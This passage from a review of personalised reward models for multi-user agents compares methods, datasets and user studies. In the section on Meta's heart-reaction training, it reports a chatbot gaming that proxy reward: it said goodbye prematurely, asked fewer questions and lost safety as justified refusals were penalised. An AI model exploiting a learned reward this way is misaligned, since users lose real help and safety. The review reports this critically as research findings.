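Every user in LEMUR's experiments has a utility that is a weighted sum of the simulator's components, so non-linear utilities went untested. This is less of a gap in the field as a whole, because Kim and Choi tested users with strongly non-linear utilities, and separate reward models predicted their answers well. LEMUR's simpler variant could probably learn such users too, but the main version assumes weighted sums, and Adikari and colleagues tested neither version on them.

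A scripted user's preferences can also depend only on things its author thought to measure. If the simulator records loudness only as an average, a scripted sleeper's preferences can depend only on that average, and a robot can score almost perfectly even if its occasional clatter would wake a real sleeper.

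## Tests on preference datasets

Many preference datasets record people's own choices between texts, so they are closer to real users than simulated robots are. Researchers split each user's comparisons into two parts, fit reward models to one part, and check how well the models predict the other. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the higher reward to the response the user chose. Guessing scores 50%, and the upper limit is below 100% because people are inconsistent. If a user departs from their usual answer one time in ten, no model can get more than about 90% right.

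These tests measure how well a model predicts preferences, not how a policy trained on it behaves. The held-out responses resemble those in the training data, while a policy that maximises the learned reward may produce responses unlike any of them. Accuracy also depends only on which response scores higher, so a model can be perfectly accurate and still get the sizes of the gaps between scores wrong. Those sizes matter when an agent trades one user's reward against another's. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adds that researchers can't ask the people in an old dataset about newly generated responses. Researchers usually use language models as judges instead, and these tend to favour majority tastes.

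### Real and synthetic users

The TL;DR, PRISM and Community Alignment datasets contain real people's judgements. In TL;DR, people chose between summaries of Reddit posts, and the dataset records who made each choice. PRISM has feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on chatbot answers, and Community Alignment has choices from 15,000 people in five countries.

P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM are synthetic. The users in P-SOUPS are invented personas with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. PersonalLLM simulates users with existing reward models or weighted mixtures of them. In HelpSteer2, real people rated each answer for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, but researchers then invent users who weigh those ratings differently.

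Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured how much the users in three of these datasets disagree:

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% differ from the majority | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

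The real users agree with each other far more than the personas do. The personas in P-SOUPS disagree almost totally by design, and they never contradict themselves. The dataset can test whether a method handles conflict at all, but it gives little idea of how much the method would help real users.

### Separate models with plenty of data

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on these datasets, including a pooled reward model and a separate model for each user. A shared-structure model had the highest average accuracy on all three datasets. It learns a short numerical description of each user and feeds it, together with the text, into one common network. Separate models came second, at most 6% behind.

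The choice of method mattered most where users disagreed most. On P-SOUPS, the best and worst methods were up to 36% apart. Two methods failed to learn users' preferences however much data they had, including one that put the user's identity number in front of the prompt. On TL;DR, all but one of the methods did about equally well, so personalising gained little. The exception, which showed a language model three of the user's past choices and asked it to predict the next, performed close to chance.

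Average accuracy doesn't show how well a method serves unusual users. One of the eight PersonalLLM users agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The pooled model failed to capture this user's preferences, while the separate model preserved them. The shared-structure model only partly succeeded, despite its higher average accuracy. This is probably because its training loss adds a term for a generic user to the term for the specific user, which pulls its predictions for every user towards common tastes. A designer who wants to protect minorities may therefore do better with the separate model, even though it ranks second on average.

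These separate models had far more data than a person is likely to provide. For new users, Dong and colleagues used a separate model trained on about 100,000 of the user's comparisons as the upper limit. Answering that many would take roughly 250 hours at the pace of LEMUR's small trial with people. With only 30 to 300 comparisons per new user, one method, Group Preference Optimization (GPO), came close to this limit. GPO trains on many users to predict a user's choices from a few examples. Giving the new user the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than pooling.

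Personalising a reward model can also make it worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already ranked safe and well-reasoned answers highly and fine-tuned it for individual users. Its performance on tests of safety and reasoning then fell by up to 20% for the users in P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, but hardly changed for those in TL;DR. Some of this loss may be ordinary forgetting, which can happen whenever a model is fine-tuned on narrow data. It is still a practical problem for separate models, because a developer would have to check the safety of every user's model.

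All these results come from Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model that is now several generations old. Dong and colleagues suspect that it was too weak to learn from examples in the prompt. Later work with newer models has not confirmed GPO's advantage. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave GPO 9 to 50 comparisons per new user, and its accuracy was within a point of a pooled model's on three of four datasets.

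A newer and larger model does not necessarily solve the problem either. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on PRISM, and the largest was only 0.7 points more accurate than the smallest. Neither of these 2026 studies tested fully separate models, so the evidence that separate models perform well still comes from experiments with Llama-2.

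### Shared bases in practice

Most recent methods assume that users share a basis, as in the theory above. LoRe is the simplest. A pretrained model turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a list of numbers $\mathbf e(x,y)$, typically 4,096 of them. The reward for user $j$ is

$$\hat r_j(x,y) = \boldsymbol\alpha_j^\top B^\top \mathbf e(x,y),$$

where $B^\top$ converts the list into a few basis rewards. The user's weights on them, $\boldsymbol\alpha_j$, cannot be negative and must add up to 1. As in Park and colleagues' method, a new user's answers have to determine only these weights.

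Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use almost the same structure and call the basis rewards "reward features". Their experiments with language models showed larger gains over a pooled model when there were more users and when the users disagreed more. They also analyse how to spend a fixed budget of comparisons. Suppose $m$ users answer $n$ questions each. The difference between a model's loss on the collected data and its loss on the whole population then shrinks roughly as

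$$\sqrt{\frac1m\left(\frac{\text{variance within users}}{n} + \text{variance between users}\right)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, 1,000 users answering one question each give about one-seventh the error of 10 users answering 100 each. Asking the same 10 people more questions reduces only the first term, so some error would remain even with unlimited answers.

This advice is good for learning what a population is like, but it should not be taken too literally for personalisation. The formula describes how well the loss on the training data reflects the loss on everyone, not how low that loss can go. One answer per person is not enough to learn anybody's individual tastes, so a separate model fitted to one answer would be useless.

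LoRe's own accuracy figures are unreliable because of a fault in its released code. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the code stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred response from the punctuation alone. Correcting this lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model that LoRe starts from. LoRe's developers agreed in private correspondence that the fault had affected their results. The 98% figure was already suspicious, because Dong and colleagues estimate that people's consistency in such tasks probably doesn't exceed 90%.

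### Two successors to LoRe

A handful of answers leaves a user's tastes uncertain, so Lee and colleagues' method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), represents each user as a range of possible tastes instead of a single point. A network converts each of the user's answers into an estimate with a margin of error, and VRF averages these estimates, giving more weight to the precise ones. Each basis reward also occupies a region in the same space, and VRF gives more weight to the basis rewards closest to the user.

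VRF also makes more cautious predictions when the basis rewards conflict. If they differ on a pair, so that the weighted gap has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the predicted probability is a logistic function of

$$\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma^2/8}}.$$

Suppose a user's weights are split equally between two basis rewards, one favouring the first response by 3 and the other favouring the second by 1. The mean gap is 1, for which the ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts a 73% chance of choosing the first response. VRF predicts 65% because the basis rewards disagree. If both had favoured the first response by 1, VRF would also have predicted 73%. This adjustment improves the predicted probabilities as well as the accuracy. On PRISM, VRF's predicted probabilities differed from actual frequencies by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a pooled model.

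PerSPL, a method from Xu and colleagues, instead adds training data. Users' judgments are scarce, but a language model can generate any number of unjudged responses. PerSPL estimates which of these a given user would like, treats the confident estimates as the user's own labels, and trains on them along with the real comparisons.

To do this, PerSPL has to judge each response on its own, but comparisons don't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. For example, a model may score the chosen and rejected responses at 101 and 100 for one prompt, and at 1 and 0 for another. It gets both comparisons right, but any cut-off between "liked" and "disliked" puts at least one response on the wrong side. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each pair towards zero, which would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5. It then fits a curve for each user that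 converts scores into the probability that the user would choose the response. Training on unjudged responses raised accuracy for existing users by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the penalty, and lowered it by 2.9 to 6.5 points without the penalty.

The table shows accuracy for users who were already in the training data. Both studies used the PersonalLLM setting in which users disagree least.

| Method tested | Dataset | Comparisons per user | Pooled | LoRe | New method |
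|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRF | PersonalLLM | 45 | 94.8% | 92.7% | 96.8% |
| VRF | TL;DR | 150 | 61.5% | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| VRF | PRISM | 9 | 60.0% | 60.4% | 62.1% |
| PerSPL | PersonalLLM | 45 | 88.8% | 94.6% | 95.7% |
| PerSPL | HelpSteer2 | 50 | 63.0% | 69.6% | 71.6% |
| PerSPL | TL;DR | 150 | 64.4% | 65.2% | 70.9% |
| PerSPL | Chatbot Arena | 25 | 80.3% | 81.3% | 83.0% |

With both new methods, accuracy was at most two points lower for new users, who gave between 9 and 50 comparisons each. VRF's lead over pooling grew as users disagreed more, rising from 2.0 points to 5.3 in the PersonalLLM setting with the most diverse users.

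The gains with real users are mostly small, and the comparisons are less reliable than they look. LoRe is two points worse than pooling on PersonalLLM in one study and almost six points better in the other. The two studies used different pretrained models, numbers of users and training procedures, which evidently matter as much as personalisation does. On HelpSteer2, the pretrained reward model that Xu and colleagues started from scored 67.0% before any further training, so the pooled model in the table is a weak baseline.

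PerSPL's largest lead over LoRe is nearly six points, on TL;DR. The two methods use the same form of reward model, and when Xu and colleagues trained theirs on the labelled comparisons alone, it scored 69.0%, against 65.2% for LoRe. The rest of PerSPL, including its use of unjudged responses, therefore accounts for about two points of the lead. The Chatbot Arena result comes from only 38 unusually active users, with 571 test comparisons between them, so PerSPL's lead over pooling there amounts to about 16 comparisons.

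### Whether the personal part adds anything

A shared-structure model can beat a pooled one because it captures individual differences, or just because it learns what everybody has in common more effectively. To separate these explanations, Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into two parts:

$$\boldsymbol\alpha_j = \bar{\boldsymbol\alpha} + \boldsymbol\delta_j.$$

The first part, $\bar{\boldsymbol\alpha}$, is the same for everyone, and $\boldsymbol\delta_j$ is user $j$'s deviation from it. Setting every $\boldsymbol\delta_j$ to zero makes the fitted model a model of the whole population, and any loss of accuracy shows what the personal part contributed. The method is called Reward Basis Decomposition.

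The personalised model reached about 67% accuracy on 200 Community Alignment users with a median of 225 comparisons each, three points above the pretrained reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so nearly all of the gain came from the part that users share. The personal part didn't help even for users with more than 250 comparisons, and it slightly lowered accuracy for new users. After five answers from a new user, the personalised model scored 65.4% and the population model 66.6%. After 50 answers, the personalised model was still half a point behind. The personal part also brought no reliable gain on PRISM.

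LoRe did worse than the pretrained model in the same test. It correctly predicted 99.5% of the comparisons it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, so it had largely memorised its users' answers. Reward Basis Decomposition avoids most of this overfitting by penalising large weights.

This result could just mean that the method cannot detect individual preferences. Eldagla and colleagues checked this by constructing users with opposite preferences on 37% of pairs. A single reward direction for everyone scored 52%, and a separate direction for each user scored 91%. They also planted a preference in the PRISM data, so that half the users wanted more of some quality and the other half wanted less. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, with only about 15 comparisons per user. The method can therefore find strong individual preferences if they exist in a form it can represent.

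The people in these datasets may still disagree. Their differences may be weaker than the planted ones, or may depend on the topic in a way that a weighted sum misses. The pretrained model may also be a cause, because its developers trained it to score answers for people in general and it may have lost some of the information needed to capture how individuals differ. A personalised model can also beat a pooled one without having learned anything about individuals. A designer can check for this by switching off the personal part and testing again.

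### Users who use the rating scale differently

PRISM also records scores from 0 to 100, and people use such scales differently. One user may give a decent answer 80 and another may give the same answer 60, although both would prefer it to the same alternatives. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after the reward model has been trained. The method takes the pooled model's reward $\hat r$ for each answer and assumes that user $j$'s score is

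$$s_j = a_j\,\hat r + b_j + \text{noise}.$$

The offset $b_j$ measures how generous the user is, and the slope $a_j$ how far apart the user places good and bad answers.

The simplest approach fits $a_j$ and $b_j$ separately for each user, but a few ratings give erratic estimates. PEBS therefore treats users as draws from a common population, as described earlier, and pulls each estimate towards the population average, a technique called shrinkage. The user's own estimate gets the weight

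$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j},$$

and the population average gets the rest. Here $\tau^2$ is how much the true values vary between users, and $V_j$ is the uncertainty in this user's estimate. Suppose users' offsets have a standard deviation of 10 and a single rating has noise with a standard deviation of 20. After four ratings, $V_j$ is $400/4 = 100$, the same as $\tau^2$, so the weight is one half. After 16 ratings it is 0.8.

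Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM users. A single line fitted to the whole population predicted held-out scores with a typical error of 25.5 points. Fitting each user separately reduced this to 23.7, and adding shrinkage reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6% below the population line. Most of the improvement came from correcting the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%, while correcting the slopes alone reduced it by 0.7%. People in PRISM evidently differ a good deal in how generously they score. Age, education, region and similar traits explained almost none of the variation, so demographic groups can't replace individual data here.

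The PEBS correction leaves pairwise accuracy at 68.3%, because rescaling scores along a rising straight line never changes which of two answers scores higher, so it doesn't help predict which answer a user prefers. It matters for the scale problem because, without it, an agent that adds up users' raw scores would give more influence to people who spread their scores widely. Like standardising, though, it can't show whether those people care more.

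Raj also measured how many ratings per user each approach needs. Separate fits only matched the population line at 20 ratings, whereas shrinkage beat it from 5 onwards. At about 3 ratings, shrinkage was slightly worse than the population line, presumably because the estimates were still too noisy. Shrinkage helped 72% of users and hurt 28%. Users with few ratings and unusual habits are most at risk, since it pulls them furthest towards the average.

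### Users who ask about different things

In PRISM and Chatbot Arena, people write their own prompts and then judge the answers, so different users judge different material. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that this creates confounding, in which a hidden factor affects both what a user judges and how they judge it. Medical experts, for instance, ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and may also like jargon more than other people do. A reward model can't learn from their comparisons whether they like technical language everywhere or only in answers to technical questions.

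Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated two groups of users, one that judged answers by how helpful they were and one that judged them by how harmless they were. The first group's own type of prompt was requests for help, and the second's was attempts to provoke harmful answers. The researchers varied how often each group judged its own type. When each group saw only its own type, the reward models predicted its choices well on new prompts of that type, but their accuracy on the other group's prompts was just below 55%, barely better than guessing. Accuracy on those prompts rose as they mixed more of the other type into the training data.

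The model's design also helped, as long as there was some overlap. A network that learned one representation of the text for both groups, with a separate output for each, did better than one that took the user's objective as an extra input. Training the representation to contain as little information as possible about the user's objective helped further. Fully separate models can't use either method, because each is trained only on its own user's prompts.

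The usual test on preference datasets can't detect this problem. A user's held-out comparisons come from the same kinds of prompt as the training ones, so a model may score well on them and still fail on other kinds of prompt. This matters less for a personal chatbot, which will mostly face prompts like those its user has written before, than for an agent that trains one policy for several users and has to score the same behaviour with every user's model. If the sleeper has only compared clips of the robot at night, and the hurried flatmate only clips from the morning rush, each model has to extrapolate to half of the situations in which the robot must weigh the two flatmates' preferences against each other. The simplest remedy is to ask both flatmates about some of the same clips.

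A similar problem arises within one user's data when two qualities usually occur together. In another simulation by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, the user valued both truthfulness and following instructions. When the two had a correlation of 0.6 in the training data, accuracy was 67.8% on pairs like those in training but 59.7% on pairs where one quality came at the expense of the other. The correlation in the dataset they started from is 0.63. Comparisons that involve a trade-off reveal the most about what a user would give up, but ordinary data contain few of them.

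### When separate models win

In the theory above, a separate model's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, while a pooled model's squared error from disagreement doesn't depend on that number. A user whose differences from the average are half as large therefore needs about four times as many comparisons for separate fitting to be worthwhile.

In Eldagla and colleagues' tests, the benefit of fitting a separate reward direction to each user depended heavily on how much users disagreed. With about 15 comparisons per user and no planted preference, a direction fitted to one user predicted 54% of that user's choices, and a direction fitted to everyone predicted 57%. When the researchers planted strongly opposed preferences in two groups, with the same amount of data, the individual direction predicted 88% and the shared direction 57%.

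The number of comparisons at which separate models start to do better depends on how much each model has to learn. Raj's separate fits needed 20 ratings to estimate only two numbers per user. In the earlier simulations with 30 scripted users, grouping did better with 50 labels per user, and separate models had the higher average with 500. Dong and colleagues' separate models did well with very large amounts of data and synthetic users who disagreed sharply. For real people with a few hundred comparisons each, the evidence so far favours a model of what users share, with a personal correction that starts near zero and grows only as the user's answers justify it.

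Separate models are most useful for people who have plenty of data and whose tastes differ sharply from the majority's, because shared structure serves these users worst. They also make sense when there are very few users, because most of the methods in this section draw on data from dozens or hundreds of other people, while the two flatmates have only each other's data to draw on. On the clips where the flatmates disagree, a pooled model's average accuracy can be no higher than 50%, so even a rough model of each flatmate would be an improvement.

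## Studies with live participants and deployed systems

Recorded choices can show how well a reward model predicts a person's preferences, but only that person can say whether they like how an agent trained on the model behaves. Few studies ask participants to judge a trained agent, and most of those involve one user at a time.

### LEMUR's trial with people

Adikari and colleagues repeated their Cheetah experiment with members of their own team in place of the scripted users. They gave one person written instructions to prefer fast forward running and the other to prefer calm, low-effort movement. A browser played two 50-step clips side by side, and the user picked one, called them equal, or skipped the pair. Each person answered 200 questions in under half an hour, split into eight sessions of 25. After each session, the system updated the reward models and trained the policies for 60,000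 steps.

For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary agent on each person's answers alone. One ran with long, bounding strides, while the other moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. LEMUR produced a set of policies, one of which the paper describes as balanced between the two users. The paper supports this only with a sequence of images, and reports no scores or ratings of the finished gaits from either user.

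The trial shows that a few hundred human answers can produce visibly different gaits, and Adikari and colleagues claim only that the method is feasible. Their users knew the method and followed instructions, so they had nothing at stake in the result. The researchers didn't compare separate models with a pooled model, although they could have trained one on the same answers. Both users judged the same pairs of clips, so the researchers could easily have reported how often the users disagreed. Without that figure, it is unclear how much conflict the method had to handle.

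It is also unclear which kind of reward model the trial used. In LEMUR's main version, each question comes with a stated trade-off that may differ from the user's own. People can't easily answer such questions, and the paper's descriptions of the instructions and interface mention no such trade-offs. The simpler variant, which fits each user's plain choices, would suit the trial better, but the paper doesn't say that the researchers used it.

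Outsiders might find it inconvenient to attend eight sessions with training in between. The delays look avoidable, because every question used clips from the exploration phase, so the researchers could have asked all 200 questions before training began.

### Robots and outside participants

Outside participants don't necessarily express their own preferences. In *CRED* (2026), a study of how to choose informative questions, participants compared six pairs of robot trajectories per task, and the learned rewards then controlled physical robots. The instructions mentioned, for instance, that routes across grass might use more energy. This guidance defined the correct reward that the researchers needed to measure accuracy, but it also gave everyone the same preferences.

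Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, came closer to a real conflict. In their example, a robot must put a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, the shelf for cooked meals has some space, and the toy shelf has plenty, so people disagree about where the banana should go. The researchers collected rankings from several people with different preferences, using a simulated lunar lander and a real robot. They report that their method needed less data than the alternatives they adapted.

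The method fits several reward functions to everyone's answers without recording who gave which answer. Comparisons of two clips can be too little information for this, so users rank $K$ clips at a time. With unlimited rankings, the method can recover $M$ reward functions if

$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor!$$

Under this condition, learning two reward functions requires rankings of six clips. Separate reward models need only ordinary comparisons, because the system records which user gave each answer. They also link each reward function to a user, and a robot needs that information to serve the person in front of it.

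Myers and colleagues did not sort the data by person because doing so leaves less data for each model, and because one person may have several sets of preferences, like a usually timid driver who is in a hurry. The second objection is a good one, and it also applies to learning a separate model for each user, as in the earlier example of the user who changes shifts.

### Personalised chatbots

People have judged personalised chatbots more often than shared robots, though the chatbots were not always personalised for the people judging them. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used a language model to extract lasting facts about 50 real users from 550 of their conversations. Three paid raters then decided which facts should influence the answer to a new prompt. Five language models answered the prompts with and without the relevant facts, and the same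 raters said which version they preferred.

The raters found 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones. Even the best models' personalised answers scored only slightly above neutral on average. The earlier stages also had problems. One extracted "fact", that a user was learning French, came from a single translation request. The raters considered about 20% of the facts relevant to a given prompt, while language models selected 40–60% as relevant.

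Zhang and colleagues also trained several small reward models to predict the raters' preferences. The rank correlation between predictions and ratings reached only about 0.3, but the raters' own scores had a correlation of only 0.325 with one another. If the target was the average of the three raters' scores, a fourth similar rater would be expected to reach about 0.44, so the reward models fell short of a human rater by about 0.14.

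Each model in Zhang and colleagues' study learned the combined judgements of three people who were guessing what a stranger would like, so the study doesn't test separate reward models for each user. Zhang and colleagues say that the user should ideally be the judge, and they suggest user-specific reward models as future work. Their study does show that an answer can use accurate, relevant facts about a user without people liking it any better.

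*Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports much more favourable results without live raters. A language model summarises each user's past conversations in a short description, which a shared reward model uses to score answers. The two models are trained alternately, and the summariser is rewarded more when its description helps the reward model predict the user's choices. On recorded choices from 1,000 PRISM participants, this method was about three percentage points more accurate than pooling.

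They then gave the descriptions of 308 new users to GPT-4o, a 2024 chatbot model. Its personalised answers beat its ordinary ones 72% of the time, as judged by another reward model trained on users' survey answers about the qualities they value. However, that kind of model correctly predicted only 62.6% of users' recorded choices. If its mistakes were random, it would have reported a win rate of at most 62.6%, even if users had preferred every personalised answer. So either the judge was more accurate on these pairs than on recorded ones, or it favoured personalised answers for reasons unrelated to users' preferences. Zhang and colleagues found such a bias in several language models, which gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned a user's traits, though this made little difference to people.

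Another result from Nam and colleagues suggests that the descriptions partly make up for a weak judge. When GPT-4o predicted which answer a new user had chosen, the description raised its accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%. The newer GPT-4.1 scored 74.35% with or without it. Users could also read and correct the descriptions, which they can't do with a neural network's parameters. Nam and colleagues propose this but did not try it with users.

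### A deployed system that learns from reactions

Meta has trained a chatbot on feedback from the people who use it, but with one reward model for all of them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people can give to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. They fitted one model to a million examples to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. They then trained the chatbot on this reward and two others, for helpfulness and safety, which were based on hired annotators' judgements. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and set the weight on hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

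In a live test, the researchers randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase at the highest weight is clear. The 9.7% increase at the lower weight is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user may send many.

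The side effects came from training on hearts, which people often leave as they end a friendly conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes turn after turn, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals, and safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts. A set of policies like LEMUR's could have a similar weakness, since those at the ends of the range rely almost entirely on one user's reward model and would exploit its errors most.

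The experiment doesn't test a separate reward model for each user, because its three rewards represent hearts, helpfulness and safety. All users' reactions go into one model, and everyone assigned to a version gets the same policy. A user who never leaves hearts counts as having rejected every answer, so the users who do leave them largely determine what the chatbot learns.

A company would pool this kind of feedback because each user gives so little of it. Users give a heart to only about one answer in a thousand, so an average user would have to receive 20,000 answers to leave 20 hearts. Han and colleagues could learn what users like as a group from such sparse data, but could not have fitted a useful model to most individuals.

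### Resolving conflicts by argument

Civit and colleagues dispense with learned rewards. Their assistive robot gives older people physical tests of frailty. When a test goes wrong, the caregiver and the person in care may disagree about repeating it. Each selects reasons from a list, and the robot adds reasons from its own observations. Every reason has a base score between 0 and 1 and supports or attacks an option or another reason. If $\tau$ is the base score of an option or reason, and $E$ is the total strength of what supports it minus that of what attacks it, its final strength is

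$$\sigma = \begin{cases} \tau + (1-\tau)\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E > 0,\\[2ex] \tau - \tau\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E \le 0.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the caregiver gives two reasons for repeating a test, the person in care objects that they are short of time, and all the base scores are 0.5. Repeating the test has $E = 0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5$, which gives it a strength of 0.6. Not repeating has a strength of 0.4, so the robot repeats the test. If the person then loses their balance, the robot adds a fall warning with a strength of 0.6. This lowers $E$ to −0.1, the strength of repeating becomes 0.495 and that of not repeating becomes 0.505, so the robot stops repeating tests.

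This approach suits a robot that meets someone only once, since it needs no comparisons and adapts immediately. People can also trace how each reason affected the decision. But someone has to list the reasons and decide how they relate. Civit and colleagues did this with healthcare professionals and people in care. They then tested the system by working through examples and computing its decision for every combination of reasons. They report no trial in which people used it.

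In those computations, when the caregiver wants to repeat a test and the person in care does not, the robot declines to repeat it in 83% of the 262,144 possible combinations. Without the reasons about falls, this drops to about 50%. The robot's caution evidently comes largely from how the designers connected the reasons, although these percentages are shares of possible combinations, not of real cases.

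Comparing different people's scores is still a problem. In another example, the caregiver gives a crowded schedule a score of 0.9, the person in care gives accuracy 0.7, and the robot does not repeat the test. After some cancellations, the caregiver lowers the 0.9 to 0.6, and the robot decides to repeat the test. A less honest caregiver could have left the score at 0.9. Adding one's own reasons also has much more effect than rebutting someone else's. With every reason active, one that bears directly on the decision contributes 0.11 to 0.15 to an option's strength, while the caregiver's reply that the tests won't take extra time contributes less than 0.005. Civit and colleagues suggest that a later version could detect manipulation.

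Learned rewards are useful for choosing among thousands of slightly different gaits, where argumentation would be clumsy. The two could be combined by using reward models to produce a few good policies and the users' reasons to choose between them. LEMUR leaves that last step open.

### What a study of a shared agent would measure

No published study appears to have had independent people with a real conflict share one agent trained on a separate reward model for each of them, although one may have been overlooked. Adikari and colleagues call a larger study with independent participants the natural next step.

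Such a study could recruit pairs of people who already share a home or a care arrangement. Each person would give only their own view. Both would judge some of the same clips, to measure how often they disagree, and each would judge some clips twice, to measure their consistency. The researchers would then train one set of policies on separate reward models and another on a pooled model, using the same answers and training method for both. If the training methods differed, any difference in results might come from the optimiser, as it may have in LEMUR's simulations.

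The natural measure of success is regret, the reward a user loses because the agent acts on a learned reward instead of the true one. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) used it with 101 online participants. If $U$ is the user's true utility, $\xi^*$ the best behaviour under it and $\hat\xi$ the best behaviour under the learned reward, the regret is

$$U(\xi^*) - U(\hat\xi).$$

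Nobody knows $U$ for a live participant, so researchers would need a substitute. They could show each participant the finished policies without saying how they were trained, and count how often the participant prefers a policy other than the one their own reward model ranks highest. This would also reveal when a reward model predicts old comparisons well but gives the wrong scores to the behaviour that training produces.

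The compromise could be poor even if each person's regret is low, so the study would also have to test the trade-offs the system predicts. If it predicts that a slower gait inconveniences the hurried flatmate a little and helps the sleeper a lot, both should agree after living with each gait for a week. Asking them again after a month would show whether their preferences had changed. Researchers could also tell half the pairs how the system combines the rewards, and check whether those participants start to exaggerate their preferences.

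The number of pairs a study needs depends on how large the benefit is. Suppose each pair jointly chooses between a policy from separate models and one from a pooled model. If 70% of pairs would choose the policy from separate models, about 50 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only 60% would, the study would need about 190 pairs. At 200 comparisons per person and LEMUR's pace, those 190 pairs would spend somewhat under 200 hours answering in total, which a funded project could afford. Letting every pair live with a robot for weeks would cost far more.
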